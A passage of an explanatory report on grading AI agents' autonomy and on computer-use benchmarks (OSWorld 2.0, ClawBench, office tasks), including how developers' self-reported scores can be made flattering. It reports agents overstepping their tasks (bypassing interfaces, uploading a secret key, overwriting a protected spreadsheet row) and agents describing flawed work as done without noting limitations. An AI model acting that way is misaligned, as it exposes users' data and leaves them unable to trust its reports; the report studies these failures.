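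However, the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry puts agents from Copilot Studio at L2 to L4, and describes them as asking the user for confirmation. Both grades could be right for different agents, because Microsoft's customers design them. One company might build an assistant that helps staff fill in leave requests, and another an agent that answers suppliers overnight. The annotators' rule was to grade the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, which favours the higher range. A grade set this way shows what Copilot Studio permits, and may be well above the autonomy of the agents a typical customer uses.

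### What the companies disclose

A buyer would also want to know how well an agent works at its level of autonomy, but only 9 of the 30 products had published results on capability benchmarks, such as tests of coding or computer use. The annotators found none for Copilot Studio. They could establish that its agents may run without supervision, but not how often those agents succeed.

Information about safety was scarcer. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products and no information about outside testing for 23. They counted four agent-specific system cards (developers' reports on a system's safety tests), covering ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is the clearest case, since it describes the agent together with its browser, connectors and tool for running code.

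The count of four agent-specific system cards may be too high. The evidence for Claude Code is a section on the misuse of agents in the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model for developers and isn't one of the 30 products. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only two agent-specific cards, those for ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

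A company that publishes no test results may still have run tests. Microsoft, for instance, says it has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot for security weaknesses, but it doesn't post the findings on its public page and refers readers to a separate portal. A large customer may learn more from a company's sales representative than the annotators could from the web.

### Grading Dots and Duet

OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, which start some work without being asked, appeared too late for the Index, but a reader can grade them the same way.

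In OpenAI's dinner demonstration, the dot holds the order until the user approves it. This is mostly L4, since the dot has done the planning and needs only a decision. When a dot proposes an assignment and waits for the user to accept it, it resembles an L1 agent, which may suggest actions but needs approval to carry them out. When it does background research that nobody asked for, the user is close to being an observer, although OpenAI limits the dot to read-only tools for such work.

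Because users can add their own rules about when a dot must ask, two customers could have the same dot at different levels, as with Claude Code. To give a single grade, an annotator would need to know the default rules and how many people change them. The grade would also depend on whether a dot continues with other parts of a task when its user doesn't reply and whether the user can take over its browser partway through, neither of which is clear from the dinner demonstration.

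Duet also looks like L4 in Anthropic's example of the café owner, since it asks her before making the payment or emailing the investor. When it drafts a reply for her to edit, it is closer to L2.

The inspection that Duet requests from the county is difficult to grade, because the example shows no approval for it. The owner may have approved the request earlier or given Duet general permission to arrange inspections. Duet may also not treat a message to a county office as something that "matters". It would then still be at L4, because an L4 agent needs approval only for consequential actions, but it would be considerably more autonomous than a reader might expect from the payment and the email.

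L4 is the best single grade for both products, though a careful annotator would probably record a range. The grade can't show which product is more autonomous, because an agent that asks for approval ten times a day and one that asks once a month can both be at L4.

### Problems with grading from documents

Many of the wide ranges come from the scale itself, which combines what the user can do with what she has to do. A person using ChatGPT agent can take control at any time, which suggests L2, or leave it alone until it needs her at the checkout, which suggests L4. It would help to record separately the least involvement the agent requires and the most it permits, under both the default settings and the loosest ones. For ChatGPT agent, this would replace "L2 to L4" with the statement that the user can step in at any time but has to act only at certain points.

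The documents may also describe an agent's behaviour inaccurately. A company may state on a help page that its agent asks before taking consequential actions, but the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues warn that this may be difficult. An agent that mistook the files in a shared folder for duplicates could delete the folder without asking, contrary to the help page. The annotators could not have detected this because they didn't record how the agents performed on tasks.

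An agent's autonomy also depends on how its users behave. Feng and colleagues worry that people will approve requests without reading them. A user who does this is formally an approver, but her agent works almost unsupervised. Records of real use can reveal such habits, and Anthropic has used data from its developer platform and Claude Code to study autonomy in this way.

The grades are old for such a fast-changing market. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page gives the cutoff as 31 December 2025. The Index therefore leaves out Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork, ChatGPT Work, Dots and Duet, but covers Atlas, which OpenAI has shut down. Its front page is headed "Updated 2025 Edition", but a 2026 edition doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The grades are still useful as a record of 2025, and the list of fields is a good checklist for assessing newer agents.

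### Inspecting the code or running the agent

An annotator with access to an agent's code would not have to rely on its maker's description. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring the orchestration code, the part of the harness that runs the model and its tools, by how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight people have over it. The paper demonstrates the method on applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Because the annotator doesn't have to run the agent, the method costs little and doesn't risk sending a real email by mistake.

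Suppose an expense agent's code always pauses before submitting a claim and waits for the user to click a button. The inspector then knows that no claim goes out without a click, regardless of how the agent is advertised. She might also find no such pause before the agent emails the finance department. A similar rule in Duet's code would answer the question about the county inspection.

Outsiders can't do this for most commercial agents. Of the 30 products in the Index, 23 are fully closed, and among the four companies' products only OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for programmers, have an open harness. Staufer and colleagues relied on documentation even for the open products and did not analyse their code. Companies presumably keep the code closed partly to protect it from competitors, and perhaps also because an attacker could learn from it which actions need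 no approval.

Even if the code were open, an inspector often couldn't tell how frequently an agent would request input from the user. In many agents this depends on the model's output, so she can see that the harness allows such requests, but not whether they will come twice a day or never. Feng and colleagues similarly think that code inspection is a reasonable first step but misses how the user and the agent interact.

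"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a tester runs the agent with a person or another AI available to help. The tester first sets a target success rate. If the agent reaches it without help, it is graded L5. Otherwise, the helper gives approvals in the next round (L4), then answers questions (L3), and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the target. This works for closed products too, because the tester needs only an account.

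This procedure is weak because it makes the level depend on capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. For example, an agent might complete 70 percent of its tasks alone, 85 percent with approvals and 95 percent when it can also consult the user. It would be at L5 if the target were 65 percent, L4 if it were 80 percent and L3 if it were 90 percent. If the company then installed a better model that completed 92 percent of the tasks alone, the agent would be at L5 for all three targets, even though the company had not changed when the agent asks for help.

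The helper's notes could fix much of this. In the proposal, the helper already records each kind of involvement, and the tester could also record the reason for it. A payment approval that the company requires is evidence about the agent's design, so the tester should count it separately from help given because the agent couldn't find the payment page, which is evidence about its capability.

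## Developers' own score tables: computer use on OSWorld

Few of the products in the AI Agent Index came with published results on how well they work, but the largest developers regularly publish scores for computer use. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promoted its ability to use a person's computer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. OpenAI's evidence included a score of 72.6 percent on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. Anthropic had reported 77.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 two days earlier, and Google has reported 69.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These scores should not be read as a ranking, because the three companies did not run the same test.

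### How OSWorld runs a task

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the original OSWorld with several partners in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, a configuration file first prepares the machine, for example by opening a spreadsheet. The agent then receives an instruction and works on the machine until it stops or runs out of steps. Finally, the software collects the relevant files and settings, and a script written for that task checks them, so an agent can't normally pass just by saying it has finished.

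Most of the original tasks are short. In one example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent has to fill the background of an image with green. A much longer task takes 104 steps, in which the agent checks students' multiple-choice answers against the key and enters the scores in a spreadsheet. Only about 12 percent of the tasks need more than 20 steps. Even so, the best model in the first tests completed 12.24 percent of all the tasks, while people completed about 72 percent.

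In July 2025, XLANG Lab replaced this version with a corrected one, announced in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). The lab fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty and made it possible to run the whole benchmark in under an hour. It also began to separate results it had checked from those that developers reported themselves. The lab normally has to run an agent itself to verify its score, although institutions it trusts can send their records instead. Testers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so two verified scores may not cover exactly the same tasks.

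By June 2026, the corrected version of OSWorld was close to saturated, the point at which the best systems score too near the maximum for a benchmark to separate them. *OSWORLD 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) reports a score of 83.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' documents lists Claude Fable 5 at 85.0 percent and GPT-5.5 at 78.7 percent. All three scores are above the 72 percent that people achieved on the original tasks, but XLANG Lab doubted that computer use was a solved problem.

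### What changed in OSWorld 2.0

The lab released OSWorld 2.0 on 26 June 2026. It has 108 tasks. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

One task is a harder version of the employee's claim for eleven receipts. The agent has to submit a reimbursement claim through an old-fashioned company portal, following instructions in a PDF. The evidence is spread across a mailbox and a bank account, and some receipts show several dollar amounts, only one of which is correct. The agent also needs an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives and changes one of the figures. There is also an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve from the documents, so it has to ask the user before submitting.

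To make such tasks repeatable, the lab built its own copies of 31 websites, including a mailbox, a bank and a team chat. Real websites change their layouts and block automated visitors, which would make scores from different dates hard to compare. Another model simulates the user and answers questions from a fixed set of facts about the task. An agent can therefore ask for a missing document and get it, whereas agents in the original OSWorld were told not to ask.

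These additions have little effect on the total score. Yuan and colleagues label only 10 of the 108 tasks as having an environment that changes partway through, and only 6 as requiring the agent to consult the user on its own initiative. An agent that never consulted the user could still get a high score.

The standard limit is 500 steps per task. A step is one round of looking at the screen and acting, but some agents can send several clicks or keystrokes in one step. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, averaged 482 actions in 103 steps when the testers allowed such batches. The limit therefore restricts how often an agent can look at the screen more than how many actions it can take.

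### Binary completion and partial score

Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, such as whether the claim contains the right amount. The scripts check only the final state of the machine, so the agent can do the work in any order. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, the benchmark's lead author, said her team gave more weight to important and difficult checkpoints. For example, entering a name correctly might earn much less credit than getting the fact on which the whole task depends right.

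Suppose a task has m checkpoints with weights w₁ to wₘ that add up to 1. Let c be 1 for each checkpoint the agent passes and 0 for each one it fails. The score for the task is

s = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

For a benchmark of N tasks, the two measures are

partial score = (sum of s over all tasks) / N

binary completion = (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

Anthropic uses the name "strict pass rate" for binary completion.

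Suppose an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the agent gets everything right except the account number for the payment. Its partial score for the task is 26/27, or about 96 percent, but its binary completion score is 0. If the agent made one such mistake on every task, it would average 96 percent on partial score and 0 on binary completion. A second agent that finished half the tasks perfectly and did nothing on the rest would get 50 percent on both.

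As with the month-end reports, the better measure depends on whether a person checks the result. If nobody does, binary completion is closer to what the customer needs to know, because one wrong account number may make the other 26 entries worthless. If an employee checks the claim anyway, she may be glad to have only one number to correct, but the partial score doesn't measure how long she takes to find it. Binary completion can also be too harsh, because an agent may fail over a checkpoint that few customers would care about.

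Every finished task scores 1, so readers can calculate the average credit on unfinished tasks from the two published numbers. It is (P − B)/(1 − B), where P is the partial score and B is binary completion. If a developer publishes only P, readers cannot tell whether an agent nearly finishes every task or finishes many and fails badly at the others.

### The authors' first results

In the first tests, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a binary completion of 20.6 percent and a partial score of 54.8 percent. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0 percent and 49.5 percent, respectively. On the tasks they didn't finish, the formula gives Opus 4.8 an average credit of 43 percent and GPT-5.5 42 percent. Their failures were about equally bad, and Opus 4.8 was ahead because it finished more tasks. Most failures must have been worse than the claim with one wrong number, or the averages would be much higher.

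Which company's model scores higher can depend on the measure and the step limit. GPT-5.5's partial score was slightly above Claude Opus 4.7's 48.9 percent, but Opus 4.7 completed 18.2 percent of the tasks, five points more than GPT-5.5. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 still completed 13 percent, while Opus 4.7, sending one action at a time, completed only 4.6 percent, according to the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. With 500 steps and the same setting, Opus 4.7 reached 13.9 percent.

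The models also differ in cost, which the scores alone don't show. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Dividing these figures by each model's binary completion rate gives roughly $350 per completed task for Opus 4.8 and $196 for GPT-5.5. A customer with a deadline might be happy to pay the difference.

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed between 20 and 24 percent of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents could usually click the right button or write working code, but over hundreds of steps they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the work, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted results without checking them. They spent less than 7 percent of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. One booking site had a pop-up that moved around the screen,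 so its close button had moved by the time the agent decided where to click.

The two companies' models also tended to fail differently. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly instead of using the spreadsheet program, and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. Opus 4.7 kept the row but missed a colleague's approval of one of the purchases. Editing the file directly can be efficient, and partly explains why GPT-5.5 needed so little text per task, but a person watching the screen may not notice what went wrong.

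Agents sometimes take shortcuts that would worry an employer, even when they complete the task. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them. One agent uploaded a project to a code-sharing site along with a secret key that gave access to another service. The benchmark reports such problems separately, so neither the partial score nor binary completion fully reflects them.

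### Three launch scores

XLANG Lab has since issued a new release of the tasks, dated 8 August 2026, and all three launch scores come from some form of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes its testing in the most detail. Anthropic used the standard 500 steps and screen resolution, set the model to its maximum effort and averaged five runs. Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9 percent and a strict pass rate of 41.7 percent. Its average credit on unfinished tasks works out at 62 percent, so it was also much closer to finishing its failed tasks than Opus 4.8 had been in June.

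However, Anthropic added Yuan and colleagues' later corrections and its own fixes to how some tasks were set up and graded, which it had reported to them. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the checks that need a model's judgement, whereas they had used Claude Sonnet 4.6. These checks make up only about 12 percent of the total score in the June release. Anthropic warns that its results are not directly comparable to those from earlier releases.

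The changes probably made a considerable difference. Steel.dev, a website that collects published scores for agents, lists Anthropic's July scores as 70.6 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 66.1 percent for Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic re-ran the same two models for the new system card, they scored 75.4 and 72.9 percent. Chance may account for some of the increase, and correcting a faulty task ought to raise scores, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic acted improperly. But the same models gained five to seven points, which is as large as the difference between many rival models.

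Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the safeguards that customers get, and gave it zero for any task that a safeguard interrupted. The model scored 77.9 percent and would presumably have scored somewhat higher without that rule.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's 72.6 percent as a partial score on the offline set, a subset of tasks that work without internet access. The figure is the highest score at any effort level. OpenAI also used a simulation to estimate the time per task, which is useful to customers and which most developers leave out. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7 percent. The launch table doesn't include binary completion, so it is unclear how many tasks Astra finished. If its average credit on unfinished tasks was between the 43 percent of Opus 4.8 and the 62 percent of Fable 5.1, it would have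 completed between 28 and 52 percent of the tasks.

OpenAI's table has Astra ahead of Claude Opus 5, at 70.2 percent. The lead is 2.4 points, which on the full benchmark would be the credit for about two and a half tasks. The table gives no score for Fable 5.1. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it used Claude scores obtained with the official settings and reproduced by the benchmark's creators, rather than those from Anthropic's modified test. That was reasonable, since a score from the modified test would have misled readers, but it also let OpenAI introduce "the world's best computer use model" without a score for Anthropic's newest model.

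Google's 69.2 percent for Gemini 4 Argon is also a partial score on the offline set. Steel.dev's entry describes it as the best of three runs with Google's own harness and the official grading software. The model tried every task once per run, and Google reported the run with the highest total. This raises the score far less than choosing the best attempt at each task would. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of three will on average be about 1.7 points above the model's true mean. Argon's average was therefore probably a little lower than 69.2 percent.

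| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial score | 77.9% | 72.6% | 69.2% |
| Binary completion | 41.7% | Not in the launch table | Not in Steel.dev's entry |
| Tasks | August release with later fixes, some by Anthropic | Offline set of the August release | Offline set of the August release |
| Result reported | Average of five runs | Highest at any effort level | Best of three runs |

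Claude Opus 5's scores give a rough idea of how much the set-up could matter. It scored 75.4 percent in Anthropic's modified test and 70.2 percent on the offline set with official settings, a difference of 5.2 points. If Fable 5.1 lost the same amount, it would score 72.7 percent, practically the same as Astra. Its loss could well be different, so Fable 5.1 may well be better than Astra, but the difference in set-up could account for its entire apparent lead.

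Astra and Argon are easier to compare because both scores come from the offline set. Selecting the best of three runs would, if anything, have favoured Argon. Astra is probably better on these tasks, but the size of its lead is less certain because each company used its own software to connect the model to the computer.

None of the three scores was measured on a product that customers can open. OpenAI tested its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. Microsoft's Copilot doesn't appear in any of these tables.

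### Self-reported scores and outside runs

An outside tester could solve much of this by running every model in the same way. Snorkel AI has done this for some models, and its leaderboard gives both binary completion and partial scores. But Snorkel is not a complete outsider, because it supported OSWorld 2.0 as a research and data partner and three of its employees contributed. It doesn't sell any of the four assistants, so it has little reason to favour one, but it benefits when people take the benchmark seriously and would find it awkward to publicise serious errors in the tasks.

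In the clearest comparison, OpenAI reported a partial score of 62.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch, according to Steel.dev, and Snorkel's run got 62.7 percent. Snorkel also reported a binary completion rate of 27.3 percent, which OpenAI had not published. The match in partial scores covers only one model, but it suggests that a self-reported score can be accurate when the developer uses the usual settings.

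The results for Claude Opus 5 are much less tidy.

| Source of the Opus 5 score | Tasks | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026, as listed by Steel.dev | Earlier release | 70.6% | Not listed |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | August release with later fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
| Benchmark authors' reproduction, in OpenAI's table | Offline set of the August release | 70.2% | Not listed |
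| Snorkel's leaderboard, higher entry | Not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Snorkel's leaderboard, lower entry | Not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |

Except for the authors' reproduction, the results are either first-hand from Anthropic or entries on Snorkel's board, and both Snorkel entries are for the model at maximum effort. Still, the partial scores for this single model range from 68.3 to 77.7 percent. That 9.4-point difference is larger than the 8.7 points between Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

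Snorkel's board lists Opus 5 twice at each of five effort levels without explaining why. The two partial scores differ by 4 to 9 points at every level, which looks more like a change in the tasks or the set-up than like chance. With 108 tasks, a binary completion rate of 44.33 percent would mean 47.9 finished tasks, which is impossible in a single run. That rate would fit 43 tasks out of 97, and the lower entry's 31.43 percent would fit 33 out of 105. Snorkel may therefore have left some tasks out, perhaps because they failed to start, and possibly different ones each time.

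An outside score also needs a date, a task release and the number of tasks. Steel.dev helps by noting the release, the settings and who ran the test for each score, and it warns that mixing releases is "the main trap". But it sorts all the scores into one list, with Fable 5.1 at the top, and many readers will look at the order and skip the notes.

### Scores for the newest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a partial score of 89.3 percent for the model, but on the offline set of yet another version of the benchmark, OSWorld 2.1. The same table lists partial scores of 87.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which powers Duet, 83.5 for Fable 5.1, 81.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

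Fable 5.2's 89.3 percent is nearly 17 points above the 72.6 percent reported at Astra's launch, but its lead in Anthropic's table is under 10 points. In that table, Astra's score is 6.9 points higher than at its launch, and Fable 5.1's is 5.6 points higher than at its own. The table is still a better basis for comparison than the separate launch announcements because it covers all five models on one version. However, Anthropic is one of the competitors, and readers can't tell from a partial score of 89.3 percent how many tasks Fable 5.2 finishes.

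OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is missing from the table. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use, but neither Snorkel's nor Steel.dev's OSWorld list has a score for Astra. The nearest available comparison is on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks that Snorkel also files under computer use. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it with 47.5 percent, practically tied with Fable 5.2 at 46.9. This result may not carry over to OSWorld because, according to Yuan and colleagues, graphical software is the main tool in only about a third of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam.

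### Why developers choose their own settings

A developer can gain a few points from each of several choices, including the task release, the subset, the effort level and which run to report. It can also choose which measure to publish and which rivals to include. None of these choices requires a false statement. A company could make each one for a good technical reason and still produce a flattering table, particularly if its staff see the scores before they settle on the method.

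Fixing faulty tasks is the hardest case to judge. When a correct answer gets no credit, someone should repair the grading script, and the developers are well placed to notice because they run the benchmark so often. Anthropic also did the responsible thing by reporting its fixes to the authors. But engineers have more reason to investigate the tasks their own model fails than the ones it passes. They will therefore tend to find errors that cost their model points and overlook those that gave it points it didn't deserve. Even if every single fix is correct, the corrected score can be too high, and a rival that would have benefited from different fixes doesn't get them. (Errors in grading affect other benchmarks for agents too.)

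There are legitimate reasons for most of the other choices. The offline set avoids websites that may change or go down during a test. Developers train their models to use particular tools, so a common harness could put some models at a disadvantage for reasons that wouldn't affect customers. Maximum effort shows the best a model can do, which matters to customers with difficult tasks, even if most use a cheaper setting. Anthropic leaves its safeguards on, which makes the test more like the product.

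Cost is another reason to accept developers' own scores. At $72 per task, running Opus 4.8 once through all 108 tasks costs about $7,800, and averaging five runs costs about $39,000. That is trivial for Anthropic or OpenAI but a lot for a university group that wants to test ten models. Without self-reported scores, many new models would have no score for weeks, and by then their developers might have replaced them.

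A developer could keep its preferred settings and still make its score much easier to use by adding one run with the official settings and publishing both measures, along with the number of tasks and the results of every run. Anthropic has made its scores somewhat easier to use by re-running its older models whenever the tasks changed, so comparisons between Claude models are fairly trustworthy. Under the same conditions, Fable 5.1 completed 41.7 percent of the tasks and Opus 5 completed 39.6 percent, an improvement of about two tasks out of 108.

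## Checking whether the task was done: websites and office software

OSWorld 2.0 uses copies of websites, and many of its published scores come from the companies whose models it ranks. In 2026, two groups that don't sell any of the four assistants tested agents on real websites and office software. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks on live websites in April, and the best agent completed 33.3 percent. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), published in December, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and three models scored 98 percent.

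The testers used different models and harnesses, as well as different tasks, and they decided in different ways whether a task was done. These two numbers therefore aren't enough to conclude that agents can edit a spreadsheet but can't order lunch.

### ClawBench on live websites

Zhang and colleagues collected tasks by asking people which websites they regularly used and what they would want to do there. The researchers kept tasks that involve submitting something, such as an order, a booking or a job application, and dropped simple lookups. The final 153 tasks cover 144 websites.

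A tester can't let agents place hundreds of real orders, but a copy of a shop would lack the real one's robot checks and changing layout. ClawBench therefore uses the real site and blocks only the last step:

1. A person completes the task in a recorded browser and identifies the final request, meaning the message from the browser that would place the order or send the application.
2. The agent gets the instruction, a new browser profile, a new email address and the details of a fictional user named Alex Green. It has 30 minutes.
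3. A monitoring program lets ordinary traffic through. When the browser tries to send the final request, the program saves the contents and blocks it, so the shop never receives the order.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts as judge. It compares the recording of the agent with the recording of the person and gives a pass or a fail.

In one task, described on the package page for NAIL Group's *ClawBench* (2026), the agent has to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats. To pass, it must reach the final checkout step with exactly one Pad Thai in the cart, the user's home address and the note "no peanuts".

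The scores depend less on the block than this procedure suggests. Across 1,224 runs by eight models, the program blocked a final request in 111, but the judge passed about 215. In at least 104 of the passes, then, the judge had no final request to examine and relied on the recording. One reason is that Alex Green has only a fake credit card, so for tasks that need a real one, including the Pad Thai order, the program uses a placeholder that no request can match.

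Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, 33.3 percent. The best Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 19.0 percent, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5 percent. There were 68 tasks that no model completed, although people had done all of them, in a median time of under four and a half minutes. Sonnet cost $7.51 per task attempted, or about $23 per task completed.

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs to find the causes. Eight ran into a site's defences against automated visitors, seven stopped just before the final submission, and five got stuck at login or sign-up. In most of the others, the agent chose the wrong product, invented details or repeated itself until time ran out. On the cosmetics site Soko Glam, the agent put a cleanser and a serum in the cart, went to the checkout and stopped halfway through typing the street address. GPT-5.4 usually stopped much earlier, with a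 median of only four tool calls per run.

Websites can easily recognise these agents. People left about 200 to 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, while the agents left 3 to 16 milliseconds and didn't move the mouse between clicks. An agent that can't get past a robot check has still failed its user. But a customer whose agent uses her own browser, already logged in to Uber Eats, would probably meet fewer obstacles than Alex Green, who has to open a new account almost everywhere.

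### Office files checked by fixed rules

Artificial Analysis put its files in a real OneDrive folder. The model gets a short brief and works in Excel, Word or PowerPoint through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It can't read the text of a document directly. Most tasks allow 120 turns, plus 50 more if the model has to deliver a second file, and there is a two-hour limit. The model ends the task by calling a tool named "finish".

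A program then checks the saved files item by item, without using a model, and gives partial credit. In the firm's example, the task is to put the June total in cell C5 of a list of supplies. The program checks that C5 shows 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97. Most of their lost points came from two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, all four scored between 99.5 and 100 percent. The firm tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use, so it published an article instead of a ranking.

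The 98 percent includes partial credit, but Opus 5.5's binary completion rate is nearly as high. The model lost points only on the two line-following tasks, so it must have completed the other 50, or 96 percent of the total. It is fair to call short office tasks with a clear brief "solved", at least for these models.

### The cost of using the screen

Artificial Analysis also ran the same tasks without a browser. The models got the same briefs and files, but could only run code, view images and end the task. The top models scored two to three points higher this way and cost much less. An attempt by Terra cost $0.17 in the browser and $0.087 with code, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $2.90 in the browser and $0.94 with code.

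The saving was larger on 25 longer banking tasks, which had a median of ten source files each. Code cost about 80 percent less than the browser for Terra and about 90 percent less for GPT-6 Luna. An agent with direct access to a company's files therefore has little reason to click through Excel. Computer use is worth its price mainly when the agent can't reach the software any other way, as with the expense site that had no connector.

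The models also differed in speed. Based on the amount of text each model writes, Artificial Analysis estimates that a browser task takes about 1.5 minutes with Astra and Sol, 1.9 minutes with Terra and 7.8 minutes with Opus 5.5. These estimates leave out the time the browser itself needs.

### ClawBench's later results

The figure of one task in three was out of date within weeks. By late May 2026, ClawBench's project page listed new results for the same 153 tasks, using a harness called Hermes instead of OpenClaw, the one used in the April runs.

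| Model | OpenClaw, April | Hermes, by late May |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, completed 87 tasks instead of 51. The introduction on the same project page still gives 33.3 percent as the "top score to date", which is misleading.

Chance can't explain Sonnet's gain of 36 tasks. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, two runs of the same model on the same task in the same harness had different outcomes in 21.7 percent of comparisons. If that share of ClawBench's results changed at random, about 33 would differ between two runs, but gains and losses would mostly cancel out, and the total would typically change by about six tasks. Some websites may have changed between the two tests, but the harness is the most likely cause of most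 of the gain.

ClawBench also has a second set of 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result by May, at 44.6 percent. The project's tables from May don't include any of the models in the office test. Newer models would probably do better. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, the binary completion rate of Anthropic's models roughly doubled between June and September, though on revised tasks. Live websites may still be difficult. Hale (2026) still reported problems in September in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*.

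### Why one score is so much higher

The best scores in the two tests are about 65 points apart. Changing the harness raised Sonnet's ClawBench score by nearly 24 points, more than a third of the gap. Opus 4.6 scored another 4.5 points higher. Newer models, live websites, the type of task and the grading account for the remaining 37 points or so. No published results cover the same model on both tests, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributes.

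The website defences and logins could account for a large part, since they were involved in up to 13 of Sonnet's 26 sampled failures. If the sample was typical and Sonnet would otherwise have completed all of those tasks, its April score would have been 67 percent instead of 33. That is an upper limit, because an agent that gets past a login can still order the wrong thing. The effect of defences and logins also overlaps with that of the harness, since Hermes may have handled some logins better.

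The office tasks are also easier than ClawBench's because the brief and files contain everything the model needs, and the model can correct a wrong cell before finishing. ClawBench tasks end with an irreversible step, such as placing an order, and agents often stopped just before it.

Partial credit makes little difference to Opus 5.5's result, but it would have raised the ClawBench scores. For instance, the Soko Glam run would have earned credit for the correct cart.

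Two extra runs would settle much of this. If Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 percent on the office tasks, the use of newer models could explain very little of the gap. If Opus 5.5 scored 90 percent on ClawBench with Hermes, live websites would no longer be much of an obstacle.

### Agents that report flawed work as done

The instructions in the office test tell the model to finish once it believes the work is complete. In 349 (87 percent) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model still described the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

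The 400 attempts exclude those with a perfect score, so the 87 percent isn't the share of all reports of success that were false. Suppose an agent edits 100 spreadsheets, makes a mistake in 5, and reports all the correct ones and 87 percent of the flawed ones as done. About 4 percent of its reports of success are false. If it makes a mistake in 40 instead, the figure is 37 percent. In both cases, the user can't tell from the report which spreadsheets to check.

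The models probably missed their mistakes rather than hiding them. Misreading the screen caused between 48 and 100 percent of the lost points for each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined, and a model that reads a 3 as an 8 would not detect an error to report.

Running the agent again only partly solves the problem. For the four models with published figures, including Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, between 29 and 54 percent of the losses were on items that the model got wrong on every attempt. If the model makes the same mistake each time, comparing two versions of the spreadsheet won't reveal it.

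In a similar case from ClawBench, Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and 20 Chicken McNuggets on DoorDash with the fastest delivery. It filled the cart and said both items were correct, but it never chose the fastest delivery, and its checkout request lacked the number that identifies the cart. The restaurant would have received no order, but a tester who asked the agent whether it had finished would have recorded a success.

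### How graders make mistakes

A grader can mark a failed task as done. While Sonnet was typing the address on Soko Glam, the site sent a preliminary request with the address, city and phone number empty. The request matched the pattern that ClawBench's program checks for. If the program had been the only grader, it would have recorded an order that nobody had placed.

A grader can also mark good work as a failure. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five older benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each examined every run without seeing the other's verdict. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run the models disagreed on.

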